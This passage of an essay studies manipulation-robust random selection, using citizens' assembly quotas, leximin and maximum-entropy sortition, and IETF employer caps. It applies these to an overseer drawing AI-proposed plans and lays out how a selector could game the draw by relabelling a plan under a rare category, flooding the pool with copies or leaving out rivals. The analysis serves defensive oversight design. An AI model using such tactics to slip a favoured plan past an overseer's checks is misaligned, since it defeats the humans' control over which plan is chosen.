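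If plans were labelled by the company that supplies the evening power, all these versions would share a label, and a cap of 40 percent would apply to them as a group. But an overseer who knew that the selector cared about the supplier could write a rule against favouring the friend into the safety specification, and would have less need for a random draw.

### Quotas reward looking rare

Lower limits create a different problem, and lotteries for citizens' assemblies provide evidence of it. These assemblies are panels of randomly chosen members of the public who advise on a policy. Organisers invite a random sample of people, but some groups volunteer much more readily than others, so they draw the final panel under quotas for features such as age, sex and opinion. The volunteers report these features themselves.

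*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy, with two seats for people less concerned about the climate and eight for people more concerned. Of 100 volunteers, only four are less concerned. Each of the other 96 has an 8 percent chance of selection if they all answer honestly. If one of them claims to be less concerned, that person is one of five competing for two seats and has a 40 percent chance. Nobody can check such a claim, and people can easily guess which group will be short of volunteers.

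The problem can be much worse with several quotas. *Leximin*, a widely used method, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Suppose half the panel must come from the city and half from the country, and half must be young and half old. If the pool contains no old people from the country, no panel with a young city dweller can meet the quotas, so young city dwellers have no chance of selection. Now suppose one of them falsely claims to be old and from the country. Each panel that includes this person has room for one real young city dweller. The other young city dwellers can be selected only on these panels, so leximin puts the liar on every panel to make their chance as high as possible. Flanigan and colleagues prove that a single false report can raise someone's chance from 0 to 100 percent in this way, even in arbitrarily large pools.

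They also tested the methods on data from eight real panel selections, enlarging the pools by copying every volunteer. Under leximin, a volunteer could still gain a lot by misreporting just one feature as the pools grew. The gain fell quickly under a method that keeps the highest chance of selection as low as possible. In theory, this gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a pool of n volunteers, and no method in the family they studied can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. But in all eight cases, the method gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection.

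Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, try to avoid both extremes. Their method, Goldilocks, minimises the sum

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

On real data, it kept the lowest chance nearly as high as possible and, at the same time, the highest chance nearly as low as possible. If every combination of features in the pool is common enough, c people who lie together can provably raise any one member's chance by at most an amount proportional to √c/n.

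Unlike these volunteers, a selector of plans doesn't need to lie. Suppose there are five types of power station, and each must be the main source of electricity in 20 percent of draws. Only four of the 100 schedules rely mainly on hydroelectric power, while each of the other types has 24 schedules. Plan A is one of a group of 24, so it has a 0.8 percent chance of being drawn. If the selector rewrites Plan A to rely mainly on hydroelectric power while still enriching the friend, the plan becomes one of five hydroelectric schedules and its chance rises to 4 percent. Checking the plan's label would reveal nothing wrong, because the plan really does rely mainly on hydroelectric power.

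The bounds for assemblies also don't carry over well. They limit what one person gains, and a person can take only one seat. A selector who controls 900 of 1,000 entries doesn't care which of them wins, so even if each entry has only a 0.1 percent chance, the selector has a 90 percent chance of success.

Flanigan and colleagues recommend recruiting more volunteers and using fewer quotas. The equivalent for plans is to find more honest ones under the rare labels. With 40 honest hydroelectric schedules instead of four, the rewritten A would have only a 0.5 percent chance.

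De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, take the maximum-entropy approach to these lotteries, giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. Drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas would achieve this but take far too long in practice, so their algorithm counts the valid panels instead. It worked for 78 of 86 real selections. They prove that the method also has the best possible resistance to misreporting, up to a constant factor, as pools grow.

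They then removed one category of quotas, such as age, and checked how often the panels met those quotas anyway. Their draws met them more often than draws from the earlier methods, which never met some of the removed quotas. Meeting quotas that nobody set would be useful for plans too, since an overseer can't think of every label that matters.

An overseer could use such a lottery to choose the pool, treating all verified plans as volunteers and drawing 100 of them under quotas. The selector would then no longer choose the entries, but whoever submits the plans could still influence the pool. If 900 of the 999 candidates are versions of A, spread evenly over the labels, they would get about 90 of the 100 places.

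### Two seats per employer

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, combines a random draw with a cap on sources. Each year a nominating committee proposes people for its leading positions. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, describes how the IETF draws the committee's ten voting members at random from eligible volunteers. Duke notes in a later document that no more than two of those chosen may have the same primary affiliation, which usually means the same employer.

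One organisation could take over the committee by flooding the pool with volunteers. The later IETF document has an appendix of "capture calculations", one set with no limit per organisation and one with a limit of two. If a company supplies 100 of 200 volunteers and there is no limit, it has a 37 percent chance of getting six or more of the ten votes. With the limit, it can get at most two, so a majority requires at least three cooperating organisations.

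Flooding still helps up to the limit. A company with two volunteers among 102 gets 0.2 seats on average, while one with 100 among 200 is about 99 percent certain to get both of its permitted seats. A 5 percent share cap on plans would leave the same opening. The selector would add copies until A's class reached 5 percent, which would make it five times as likely to be drawn as it was originally.

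Eligibility rules make flooding more expensive. Duke mentions a requirement that volunteers have attended three of the previous five IETF meetings, so a company would need to plan ahead and pay to send many people. A verified plan has no such history, and the only comparable barrier is its proof, which may take little effort to produce for a near-copy. The cap on affiliations depends on knowing who really works for whom, just as a cap per company in the grid example depends on detecting subsidiaries.

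### Capping the final probabilities

In a quantilized draw, a class's chance of being picked can exceed its capped share of the pool. Suppose no class may have more than 5 percent of the pool, and the draw is from the top tenth by score. In a pool of 100 entries, A's class may have five. If those five have the best scores, they take five of the ten places, so A's class has a 50 percent chance of being picked. In general, when the draw is from the top fraction q, a cap of u on the pool allows a chance of up to u/q. Keeping that chance to 5 percent when q = 0.1 would require a cap of 0.5 percent, which is half an entry in a pool of 100.

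The overseer should therefore apply the cap to the final probabilities. The highest expected score within a cap of u comes from giving probability u to the best class, then to the next best, until the probabilities add up to one. With u at 5 percent, each of the best 20 classes has a 5 percent chance. A gets 5 percent whether it ranks first or 15th and whether it has no copies or 900. Filler doesn't help either, because the number of winning places stays at 20. The selector can still get A into the draw by leaving out rivals. If A ranks 25th, omitting five better plans is enough.

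All this assumes that the overseer can recognise the copies. If 20 top-scoring versions of A pass as separate classes, they fill all 20 places. A lower cap makes this harder, since the selector needs 1/u unrecognised copies, but it also brings more lower-scoring plans into the draw.

Outsiders can check the final probabilities if the overseer turns them into tickets. Baharav and Flanigan describe how organisers of citizens' assemblies publish a list of panels, usually 1,000, in which the same panel may appear several times, and then draw one number in public. The overseer could likewise publish 1,000 numbered tickets, each naming a plan, and anyone could check that A's class has no more than 50.

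A share cap can also conflict with a trusted base distribution. The experienced operators' standard schedule and ten unusual ones make only 11 classes, so they can't satisfy a cap below 9.1 percent. A cap of 10 percent cuts the standard schedule's chance from 90 percent to at most 10, so the draw picks an unusual schedule at least 90 percent of the time, which is the same harm that removing honest repetitions caused. An overseer who trusts the operators' habits would have to exempt the standard schedule from the cap.
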